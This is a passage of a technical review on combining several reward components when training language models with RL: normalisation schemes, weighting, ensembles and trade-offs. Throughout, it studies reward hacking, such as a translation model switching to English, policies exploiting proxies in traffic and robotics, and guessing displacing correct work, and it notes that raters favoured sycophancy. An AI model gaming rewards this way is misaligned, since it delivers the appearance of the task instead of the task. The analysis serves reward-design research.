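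In the first group only one component varies, so the advantages after step 2 are still ±0.71. In the second group both vary, and the advantages are ±1.41. Step 3 rescales both groups by the same factor, so the second group's advantages remain twice as large. Without step 3, training sometimes failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues first compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's accuracy was 1.7 points higher and its rate of correct formatting 0.6 points higher. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which also separates the two groups in the example, but the smaller model then never produced the correct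 format.

The mathematics training rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, the hardest of the five test sets.

| Model | Accuracy: before training / GRPO / GDPO | Responses over the limit: before training / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
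| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

GDPO left fewer responses over the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons (five test sets for each of three models) and was more accurate in 10 of them. But all three models did worse on AIME than before training. With the smallest model, both methods reached almost the maximum length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell, so normalising the components separately did not stop the easier one from rising first.

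For code, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points when the objective combined that share with a length limit. When a third component rewarded programs that ran without errors, GDPO's pass rates were about the same as GRPO's, but fewer of its programs were faulty or overlong.

Other groups have found smaller advantages for GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models of four sizes on seven components. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. In tool-calling experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, GDPO scored higher on new prompts with three components (0.446 against 0.397) but not with two or four.

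### Equal influence and unequal importance

The group of four responses from the running example shows what separate normalisation does not fix. The table gives each response's normalised score on each component and the sum of those scores. It omits the final rescaling across the batch, which would not change the order here.

| Response | Correct | Format | Brief | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, tidy, long | +1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
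| B: wrong, tidy, short | −1.00 | +0.58 | +1.73 | +1.31 |
| C: right, untidy, long | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.31 |
| D: wrong, tidy, long | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

With the raw sum, training reinforced the wrong answer B as strongly as the right answer A. With normalisation, it reinforces B more strongly, because B is the only short response and normalisation makes a rare pass count for more. Training also suppresses the right answer C more than the wrong answer D. The three checks have equal influence, but the calculation doesn't account for which matters most or which is easiest to satisfy. Doubling the weight on correctness would change the sums for A, B, C and D to +2.00, +0.31, −0.31 and −2.00, which puts A first and D last but still ranks B above C.

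Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each component within its group, without GDPO's final step across the batch. They prove that as the group grows without limit, the correlation between component i and the advantage becomes

(1 + Z) / √(K + Y),

where K is the number of components, Z is the sum of component i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of all correlations between different components, counting each pair twice. If the components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K. For correctness and format this is 0.71 each, instead of 0.40 and 0.92. Units no longer matter either, since multiplying a component by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The theorem guarantees equal influence on the updates, but does not guarantee that every component improves.

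Their translation experiments show the effect of unequal influence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, partly because the model began answering in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's output to the base model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, and the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time.

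A better readability measure would have prevented most of the damage. When the same model translated into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, against 5.6% after MO-GRPO. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for using the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%. The judge then preferred the trained model to the base model 71.5% of the time for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Normalisation had limited how far training could exploit the faulty component, but once the component was repaired, training worked nearly as well without normalisation.

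In another experiment, the two components opposed each other. One was a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left them at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider it best to stay near the base model in such a case, but this also means that training achieved very little. When opposing components have equal influence, their effects largely cancel, and developers can settle which way the model should move only by deciding which component matters more.

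### Small differences and small groups

A component can vary a lot because of noise. In a test by Ichihara and colleagues, three scores tracked the same underlying value with very different amounts of noise. GRPO learned slowly, or not at all, from the two less noisy scores. Dividing each score by its standard deviation helps in that case.

Normalising a component does harm when the component hardly varies, because it enlarges differences that do not matter. If four responses use between 498 and 502 tokens, a normalised token count separates them as widely as a correctness check separates right from wrong. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that GDPO lost some of its training signal this way, since their length score ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among responses that qualified for it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the random error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional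 to the variance of the reward on a prompt. A designer can avoid the problem by rounding a score to the smallest difference that matters before normalising it.

Outliers cause a different distortion, because one response with an extreme score can receive most of a group's advantage. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, a 2026 report from the Chinese company Meituan, Bai, Liu and colleagues sort the scores in a group, use a logarithm to compress the gaps between neighbouring scores, and map the resulting positions onto a normal distribution. When they used this method instead of GDPO's normalisation in a small model, accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 78.6% to 81.7%.

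For pass/fail components in small groups, normalisation changes less than it appears to. In a group of four, the scores on such a component either all tie or have a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58, so dividing by it barely changes the balance between components. A rarely passed component has little influence mainly because its scores usually tie. With a pass rate of 5% on every prompt, only 19% of groups of four contain both a pass and a failure, compared with 88% for a pass rate of one half. Over many groups, format still contributes about 2.2 times as much variation as correctness, almost the same as before normalisation. In groups of 16 the ratio falls to 1.3. The theorem behind MO-GRPO does not capture this effect because it assumes groups of unlimited size.

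Olaleye and colleagues instead divide each component by its standard deviation over the whole batch, which avoids the problem of ties. But they also subtract the batch average, so responses to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages even when they are no better than other responses to the same prompt.

Some methods deliberately keep the components' original balance. *DVAO* (2026) multiplies each normalised component by its standard deviation again, so the differences between responses are again proportional to those in the raw weighted sum. CorrGRPO keeps the raw sum and changes only the divisor. GRPO divides by the square root of the sum's variance, and in an example by Hu and colleagues, one component with a large scale accounts for 91% of that variance. They replace the variance with the sum of all the correlations between components, in which every component counts equally. This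 changes how strongly each group of responses affects training, but not the order of responses within the group. CorrGRPO beat GDPO at every model size, by an average of 1.0 to 2.6 points across their coding tests. Equal influence was evidently unnecessary there, perhaps because the designers had already given the largest weight, 0.60, to passing all the tests.

### Score ceilings that differ by prompt

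The best achievable score may differ from one prompt to another. A long proof cannot be as short as a simple sum, so if brevity is scored on a single scale, some problems cannot reach the top score. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found such differences in image generation when they scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts. They argue that pushing every prompt towards one high target leads to reward hacking on prompts that cannot reach it. The more likely cause of the hacking is that training keeps pushing after a prompt has reached its best achievable score. The researchers instead blame the constant from which the usual loss subtracts the rewards, but a constant does not affect the direction of training.

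Their remedy gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the model generates a set of images for the prompt, and reward models score each image on every component. Suppose three images score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5). The third is worse than the second on both components, but no image beats either of the first two on both, so those two form the *Pareto frontier*. Training moves the scores of weaker images towards the frontier by *optimal transport*, which matches one set of points to another with the smallest total distance, here the squared distance between scores. The target is attainable because the model has already produced images with those scores. For the reward models that best predict human preferences, a later stage lets the frontier advance during training.

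With this method, 48.0% of images beat the baseline on two scores at once, which Ba and colleagues report as an 11% gain over strong alternatives. Only 17.1% beat the baseline on all four scores. People preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

GRPO partly solves this problem by comparing each response only with others to the same prompt, but it still rewards the shortest response when several are all short enough. Bai and colleagues set a separate length threshold for each prompt, equal to the average length of the base model's successful responses. Any response below the threshold gets the full score for length, so the model gains nothing by cutting further. Above the threshold, the score falls gradually as length increases.

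### Components that overlap

Normalising each component separately treats every component as if it carried new information. Suppose the mathematics model is scored by one correctness check and one format check, which are uncorrelated and each have an influence of 0.71 by the formula above. The designer then adds a second format check, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first and is uncorrelated with the correctness check. The influence of each format check becomes 0.84, and the influence of the correctness check falls to 0.47, although all three have the same weight.

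*GEOMA* (Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, listed for ICLR 2026) criticises GDPO for this double counting and uses *whitening*, also called sphering, to convert correlated scores into uncorrelated ones of equal variance. One common version multiplies the vector of normalised scores by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the components' correlation matrix. The paper reports that its method, which also changes the aggregation rule, improved average accuracy in mathematics by 1.5% over GDPO and used tokens 1.5 times as efficiently.

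Whitening can also train the model to fail a check. For two components with weights a > b, Olaleye and colleagues prove that the component with weight b gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). They observed this when training on school mathematics problems with a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format. Format counted only if the answer was right, so the two scores correlated at about 0.98 early in training, far above the threshold of 0.55. At that correlation, whitening changes the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, so a right answer in the wrong format earns the highest reward. The format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

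Even without such a reversal, the benefits are uncertain. In tool calling with three components, whitening combined with batch-level normalisation gave a training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's, but slightly lower accuracy on new prompts (0.438 against 0.446). With four components, accuracy was about 0.03 lower. In Bai and colleagues' small model, adding whitening alone to GDPO raised the instruction-following score from 78.6% to 81.3%. Their full method reached 83.6%, but scored 21.5% on creative writing, compared with 24.0% for GDPO and 30.1% before training. On their large model, they compared the full method only with GRPO. It did much better in writing and had mixed results in coding.

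A correlation matrix cannot show whether two components measure the same quality or two qualities that tend to occur together. Correct answers and sound reasoning are correlated because one helps to produce the other, and a designer may want to reward both. The correlation may also not last. In the school mathematics run, it fell from 0.98 to about 0.19 as the model learned to give right answers in the wrong format. The designer therefore has to decide whether to merge components by looking at what each one measures. Two format checks that look for the same markers should become one component with one weight, while correctness and reasoning should stay separate.

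### Several estimates of one quality

Designers sometimes measure one quality in several ways on purpose. For example, they might train an *ensemble* of reward models to score explanations, hoping that the models will make different errors. The models' scores need to be on a common scale before they are combined, which the designer can achieve by, for example, standardising each model's scores on the same reference responses. Otherwise, if the designer takes the lowest score, a model that gives low scores to everything would always determine the result.

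Three rules for combining the estimates are common. The mean weights all the models equally. The minimum uses the most pessimistic estimate. A variance penalty takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance between the models' estimates, where the designer chooses λ. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with λ = 2.

| Response | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 2 × variance |
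|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good explanation | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A poor one that two models overrate | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| A poor one that all three overrate | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The minimum and the variance penalty rank the second response below the good explanation, but the mean does not. All three rules rank the third response first because the models agree about it. Models that learned from the same preference data, or started from the same language model, are likely to agree in this way. For example, a bias towards length in the preference data could affect every model.

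Adding more models does not remove the errors they share. If each of K models has error variance s², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of their mean is s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40% compared with a single model, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a policy trained to maximise the lowest of the models' scores gains most from responses that every model overrates.

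In their review of earlier work, Olaleye and colleagues report that early studies of reward-model ensembles by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that models trained on similar data share errors. They also cite Moskovitz and colleagues' finding that the correlation between component reward models affects the point at which over-optimisation begins. A designer therefore gains more from a few models trained on different data than from many copies trained with different random seeds.

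Models can disagree because they measure different qualities, even when none is wrong. CLIP, for example, scores how well an image matches its description. When Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on CLIP for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and the score from another model of text-image match rose by 6.2%, but the scores from two models of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Taking the minimum of all four scores would confuse this trade-off between text-image match and human preference with uncertainty about a single quality.

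Ba and colleagues also remove unreliable reward models instead of averaging them with the others. During training, GPT-4o inspects the images for early signs of deterioration. If it finds any, the system drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. This can catch an error that all the reward models make, if GPT-4o does not make it too.

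## Setting the weights in a weighted sum

Even when every component is on a sensible scale, the designer must decide how much of one to give up for more of another. The weights in a weighted sum set this trade-off. If correctness has weight 1 and brevity has weight 0.2, one correct answer counts as much as five short ones. Training can then raise the score by losing one correct answer and making more than five other responses short enough. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 10 and 2 set the same trade-off. According to *SAW* (2026), designers normally fix the weights before training a language model on several rewards, although some methods adjust them during training.

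Reading weights this way makes some disappointing results less surprising. When Liu and colleagues trained their smallest model with GRPO, the share of AIME responses within the length limit rose by about 12 points for each point of accuracy lost. With equal weights, this trade greatly increases the weighted sum. A designer who thinks the trade is not worthwhile would have to weight correctness more than 12 times as heavily as brevity for the sum to fall. Even then, a small weight on a component that is easy to improve may only delay the loss of accuracy.

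The weights in a weighted sum set an exchange rate between the components' raw scores. GDPO normalises each component's scores first, so the weights set a rate between standard deviations instead. Those standard deviations change during training, so the rate between correct answers and short ones changes too.

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for staying in one language, which makes responses easier to read, knowing that this slightly reduced coding performance. It added the proportion of words in the target language directly to the accuracy score, so raising that proportion from 80% to 100% adds a fifth as much reward as getting the answer right. A correct answer entirely in the wrong language therefore scores the same on these two components as an incorrect answer entirely in the target language. DeepSeek probably did not intend these to score equally, but this does little harm if such responses are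 rare.

### Testing weights by the trades they allow

A designer can find unintended trade-offs by computing the total for a few invented outcomes before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published reward functions for self-driving cars. Their simplest test compares two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way: a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven scored the crash higher. This can happen when the credit for distance covered outweighs the penalty for crashing.

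A finer test asks how much risk the weights allow. Take a bad outcome A, a safe outcome B and a good outcome C, with total rewards G(A) < G(B) < G(C). The *indifference point* is the probability p of success at which gambling on C is worth exactly as much as settling for B:

G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A).

Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 0.5 for progress minus a penalty of 10. Driving and parking have the same expected score at the indifference point, where the probability of completing a trip is p = 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905. This means 9.5 completed trips for every crash, or one crash every 100 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than this scores better on average than a parked one. A designer who finds 100 kilometres absurd can see that the penalty is too small and work out what it should be. The distance here is proportional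 to the penalty, so a penalty of 1,000 gives 10,000 kilometres.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a car to crash at 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, to which real safety standards do not apply.

The same test works for a mathematics model that may decline to answer. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −w, guessing raises the model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% when w = 1 and 90% when w = 9. Most people would find it easier to choose the threshold than to choose w directly.

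One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that an unskilled car might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a smaller penalty and raise it to its true value as driving improves. In both cases, the final weights should depend on the task rather than on how well the current policy drives.

An exchange rate also makes sense only between things the designer values. If fuel and collisions are weighted correctly, an optimiser that uses more fuel to avoid a collision improves the overall result. But 13 of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed also rewarded hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A car may then give up distance from an erratic driver to stay near the centre of its lane, which has no value in itself. In the mathematics example, points for writing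 out many steps would be a hint of this kind, and their proper weight in the true objective is zero, however much they help early in training.

### What no set of weights can select

Some options lose under every set of weights, even though a designer might reasonably want them. Suppose three answers receive scores between 0 and 1 for correctness and readability. One is correct but unreadable (1, 0), one is readable but wrong (0, 1), and one is balanced (0.45, 0.45).

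| Weights on correctness and readability | Right but unreadable | Readable but wrong | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

If the weights add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so one of the lopsided answers always scores at least 0.5. The balanced answer always scores 0.45, so it never wins. It is still on the Pareto frontier, because neither of the others beats it on both components. If it scored 0.55 on both, it would win only for correctness weights between 0.45 and 0.55. GRPO magnifies the small difference in totals. When the weights are equal and a group consists of these three answers, the balanced one gets an advantage of −1.41 and the others get +0.71 each.

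A policy that chooses randomly between the two lopsided answers, giving each half the time, averages 0.5 on both components, which is better than the balanced answer's 0.45. If the designer cares only about averages, as with the total cost of generating text, a weighted sum is enough. But a student reads one answer at a time, and under this policy that answer is always either unreadable or wrong. When every response has to be balanced, the designer needs another aggregation rule, such as the minimum, which scores each lopsided answer 0 and the balanced one 0.45.

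The minimum helps only if training applies it to each response before averaging, in which case the randomising policy earns 0. If the designer instead averages each component over many responses and takes the lower average, the same policy earns 0.5 and again beats the balanced answer. GRPO scores each response individually, so a minimum inside its reward works as the student needs.

### Setting weights by hand

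Most designers find their weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had written a linear reward for driving, trained an agent, and then changed the weights or components until the agent behaved acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that 92% of 24 practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

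Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning choose rewards for a simple task. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its goal was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Each participant chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid.

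Most participants rated how good each state seemed, without working out what an agent would earn by staying in it. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these plausible-sounding numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. An agent that earns credit for every search or tool call can repeat a reward in the same way, though a language model that gets one score per response cannot.

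Trial and error can also produce weights that work only with the training set-up in which the designer found them. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the task, then repeated this with other settings of the same learning algorithm. The rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.04 to 0.12). For 107 reward functions written by the study's participants, correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded one that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This result is less convincing than the correlations because a difference of only 2% of the maximum score counted as better, but the correlations come from only one grid world. A designer who changes the learning algorithm or the normalisation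 should at least recheck the old weights.

People also tend to check weights only in the situations they have in mind. In the grid study, 25 of 30 rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 still worked when they were in opposite corners. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by treating the designer's reward as evidence about the true objective. The method infers which objectives could have led the designer to write that reward for the training situations, then plans cautiously in new situations.

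Designers can tune weights more effectively if they get feedback without training an agent each time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between pairs of behaviours. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. For example, agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

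In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this score on 11 practitioners who set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. All watched 15 pairs of clips, knew which clip an expert preferred, and saw the total that their current weights gave to each. Six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on this group's weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Setting the weights took many adjustments in both groups, an average of 44 with the score and 50 without. A high score shows agreement only on the clips in the set, and an optimiser may find behaviour unlike any of them.

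Language models can now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot, then revises it based on the results of training a policy with it. Most of these functions are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights, which may be why each extra round helps less. *MLREF* (2026) found that the weights a language model chose varied from round to round, so its method combines them with the measured correlation between each component and the agent's performance.

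A faster search for weights does not remove the need to judge the result independently. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling. Two of the paper's authors watched all nine and judged them unnatural, with flailing limbs. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The paper expects stronger search to widen the gap between high scores and natural movement unless natural movement becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

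### Fitting weights to people's choices

Instead of stating an exchange rate, a designer can infer one from people's choices between responses. The usual model is logistic regression, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = w₁(r₁ᴬ − r₁ᴮ) + … + w_K(r_Kᴬ − r_Kᴮ).

Fitting finds the weights that best predict the recorded choices. If the weights are 2 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, people prefer a right answer to a wrong one of the same length 88% of the time, and a short answer to a long one of the same correctness 62% of the time. They prefer a long right answer to a short wrong one 82% of the time. These weights imply that correctness is worth four times as much as brevity.

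People may want different weights for different prompts. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small *gating network* takes the prompt as input and outputs weights that are never negative and add up to 1. It can give safety a large weight on a dangerous request and a small one on a mathematics problem. The response is not part of the network's input, so a policy cannot get more favourable weights by changing how it writes its answer.

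Wang and colleagues fitted the gating network to human preferences while holding the 19 scores fixed. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. A conventional reward model with the same 8-billion-parameter base scored 83.6. ArmoRM improved mainly on difficult conversations (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and did slightly worse on ordinary conversations. Because RewardBench uses existing responses, these results don't show how accurate ArmoRM remains when a policy is trained to maximise its score.

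Fitted weights also reproduce the raters' biases. Most of the 19 scores rose with response length, so Wang and colleagues subtracted from each one the multiple of a verbosity score that brought its correlation with verbosity to zero. This correction works for the responses they used to calculate it, but it may be too weak or too strong for others that training produces.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) trained a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and then fitted the weights to human choices. Only the principle against sycophancy got a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more flattering responses. A designer who disagrees with that preference can set the weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new data. The objective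 then predicts the raters' choices slightly less well but may be closer to what the designer wants.

Williams also compared the weighted sum with six other aggregation rules, including the minimum, the median and the geometric mean. All of them beat a single preference model trained on general principles. The differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise with GPT-2-medium as the policy and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Their advantage over the single preference model shrank as the models got larger.

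This result is consistent with the example of the balanced answer, because aggregation rules rank responses differently only when some responses do well on one component and badly on another, and many of Williams's principles were correlated. Correctness and brevity conflict more often, so Williams's experiment is weak evidence that the choice of rule would matter little in the mathematics example.

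Labelling errors in the preference data can also distort the weights. In the usual fitting method, the penalty for disagreeing with a label grows without limit as the model becomes more confident, so a few mislabelled pairs can have a large influence. Muslimani and colleagues instead use a smooth version of their agreement score, which limits the penalty on any pair to 2. They prove that, in the limit where the smooth version matches the original score, errors do not change which reward function is best as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. Rewards fitted this way matched or outperformed those from the usual method on three standard control tasks.

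### Training first and choosing the mix later

A designer who can't choose the weights in advance could train one model for each plausible set of weights and compare the models. This soon requires a lot of compute, because three components with weights that sum to 1, in steps of 0.1, already give 66 combinations.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses only one training run per component. Each run starts from the same model and maximises a single reward. The method then takes a weighted average of the resulting models' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using mixing coefficients λ₁, …, λ_K that add up to 1. Changing the coefficients takes no further training, so the designer can compare responses from several mixtures before choosing one.

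In one experiment, Rame and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise news, once for completeness and once for factual accuracy. Models made by averaging the parameters of these two specialists scored above the straight line between them, which is what a designer would get by choosing one of the two at random for each prompt. The averaged models did about as well as models trained separately on weighted sums. On a measure of distance from an ideal result, where lower is better, they scored 0.367 against 0.340 for news and 1.176 against 1.186 for Reddit posts.

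Averaging works only if the specialists stay close enough to their common starting point, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. In the mathematics example, a model trained on brevity alone would probably learn to write almost nothing, and could end up too far from the others for averaging to work. A safer variant would reward correctness in every run and change only the weight on brevity, so that each averaged model can still solve problems.

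### Wrong weights and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of what happens when the weights are wrong and the optimiser improves. They used four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks and trained neural networks of increasing size on each proxy.

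| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Right components, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing component | 4 | 3 |
| Right component, measured in too few places | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly when the network reached a certain size. In one traffic task, the true objective included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, leaving its passengers stuck, so that the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving fast. Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, so a designer could not have ruled out these failures by checking the correlation.

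Of the four proxies with wrong weights, only the one that penalised lane changes too lightly became worse as networks grew. But with longer training, the Riverraid proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly also did harm, as true reward rose and then fell. Pan and colleagues chose how wrong to make each weight, so one failure in four is not an estimate of how often wrong weights cause trouble.

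Later experiments with language models suggest that wrong weights are more dangerous. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Li, Woo and colleagues, correctness fell sharply even though the components were sound and the weights were simple. Evidence is mixed on whether larger models exploit a proxy more. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and found that the larger one gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. Their proxy was a learned reward model, though, so this result does not show what larger models do with badly weighted sums.

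### Whether a single number is enough

Researchers also disagree about whether to reduce several objectives to one number. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. They note that one number can represent a weighted combination of several goals. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that agents should keep their objectives separate. They point out that weighted sums miss some balanced solutions, and that an agent trained on one fixed combination cannot easily adapt when priorities change. They also consider it too risky to rely on a single reward when building powerful systems that respect human values.

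The two papers partly address different questions, since a reward could be enough to produce intelligence without being a safe way to specify what people want. If a designer scores one response at a time, the objection about balanced solutions applies to the weighted sum, not to single scores in general. One score per response can represent any consistent ranking of a finite set of responses, and the minimum in the earlier example is such a score. Williams, citing Skalse and Abate, notes that in theory a weighted sum offers nothing beyond a single reward function, although separate components are easier to specify.

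The objection about changing priorities is more serious in practice. A total of 2 in the group of four responses could mean right and tidy or tidy and short, and nobody can tell which from the total. If the designer stores the separate scores, they can apply new weights to old responses and see which rankings change, but the trained model still reflects the old weights.

Some requirements also apply to responses as a group. A designer might want at least 95% of responses to meet the length limit and, beyond that, care only about correctness. Getting one more response under the limit is then useful only while fewer than 95% meet it. With a fixed weight on brevity, training might stop when 80% of responses meet the limit, or continue to 100% and make responses less correct, so the designer would have to change the weight as that percentage changed.

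## How easy components displace hard ones during training

*Displacement* occurs when training on several components together raises one component's score while another's falls. A designer may accept some displacement, such as slightly fewer correct answers if answers become much shorter. It becomes reward hacking when the hard component falls further than the designer would accept for the gain in the easy one.

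### A model with one easy component and one hard one

Li and colleagues prove that easily earned components dominate in the case of a single prompt with two pass/fail components. In the running example, brevity could be the easy component and correctness the hard one. The policy chooses among a useless response that fails both checks, a quick guess, and a worked solution. The *compatibility* η is the chance that a guess or a worked solution passes both checks. Otherwise, a guess is brief but wrong, and a worked solution is too long and is correct with probability ρ, the *success rate*.

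The table uses η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. The last column assumes the designer's true objective weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1.

| | Passes both | Correct only | Brief only | Neither | Average of the two rewards | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Worked solution | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.505 | 0.83 |

The worked solution is right 91% of the time and the guess only 10%. The guess still gets a higher average across the two rewards because it always passes at least one of the two checks.

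Their Theorem 1 covers every *symmetric* aggregation rule, meaning one whose total stays the same if two components swap scores. The rule must also give more for passing one check than for passing none, and at least as much for passing both as for passing one. Under such a rule, if η and ρ are below 1, GRPO drives the probability of a quick guess towards 1, whatever the starting policy.

The proof compares the two kinds of response case by case. With probability η, the guess and the worked solution each pass both checks and score the same. Otherwise, the guess passes one check, while the worked solution passes one with probability ρ and none with probability 1 − ρ. A symmetric rule gives the same score for passing either check alone, so the worked solution never scores higher than the guess and sometimes scores lower. Since a higher score never lowers a response's advantage within its group,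 guesses have a higher average advantage than worked solutions at every stage of training.

An easy component can take a long time to displace a hard one, and training may appear to be going well before it does. Li and colleagues calculated how training would change a policy that starts with 45% worked solutions, 5% guesses and 50% useless responses. At first, worked solutions became more common and the true objective rose. Guesses then displaced them, reaching 99% of responses after about 10,000 updates, and the true objective fell towards 0.19.

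If the designer valued correctness and brevity equally, guesses would be the better choice. They are worse only if ρ times the true weight of correctness exceeds the true weight of brevity. Here the product is 0.81 and the true weight of brevity is 0.1, so guesses are worse.

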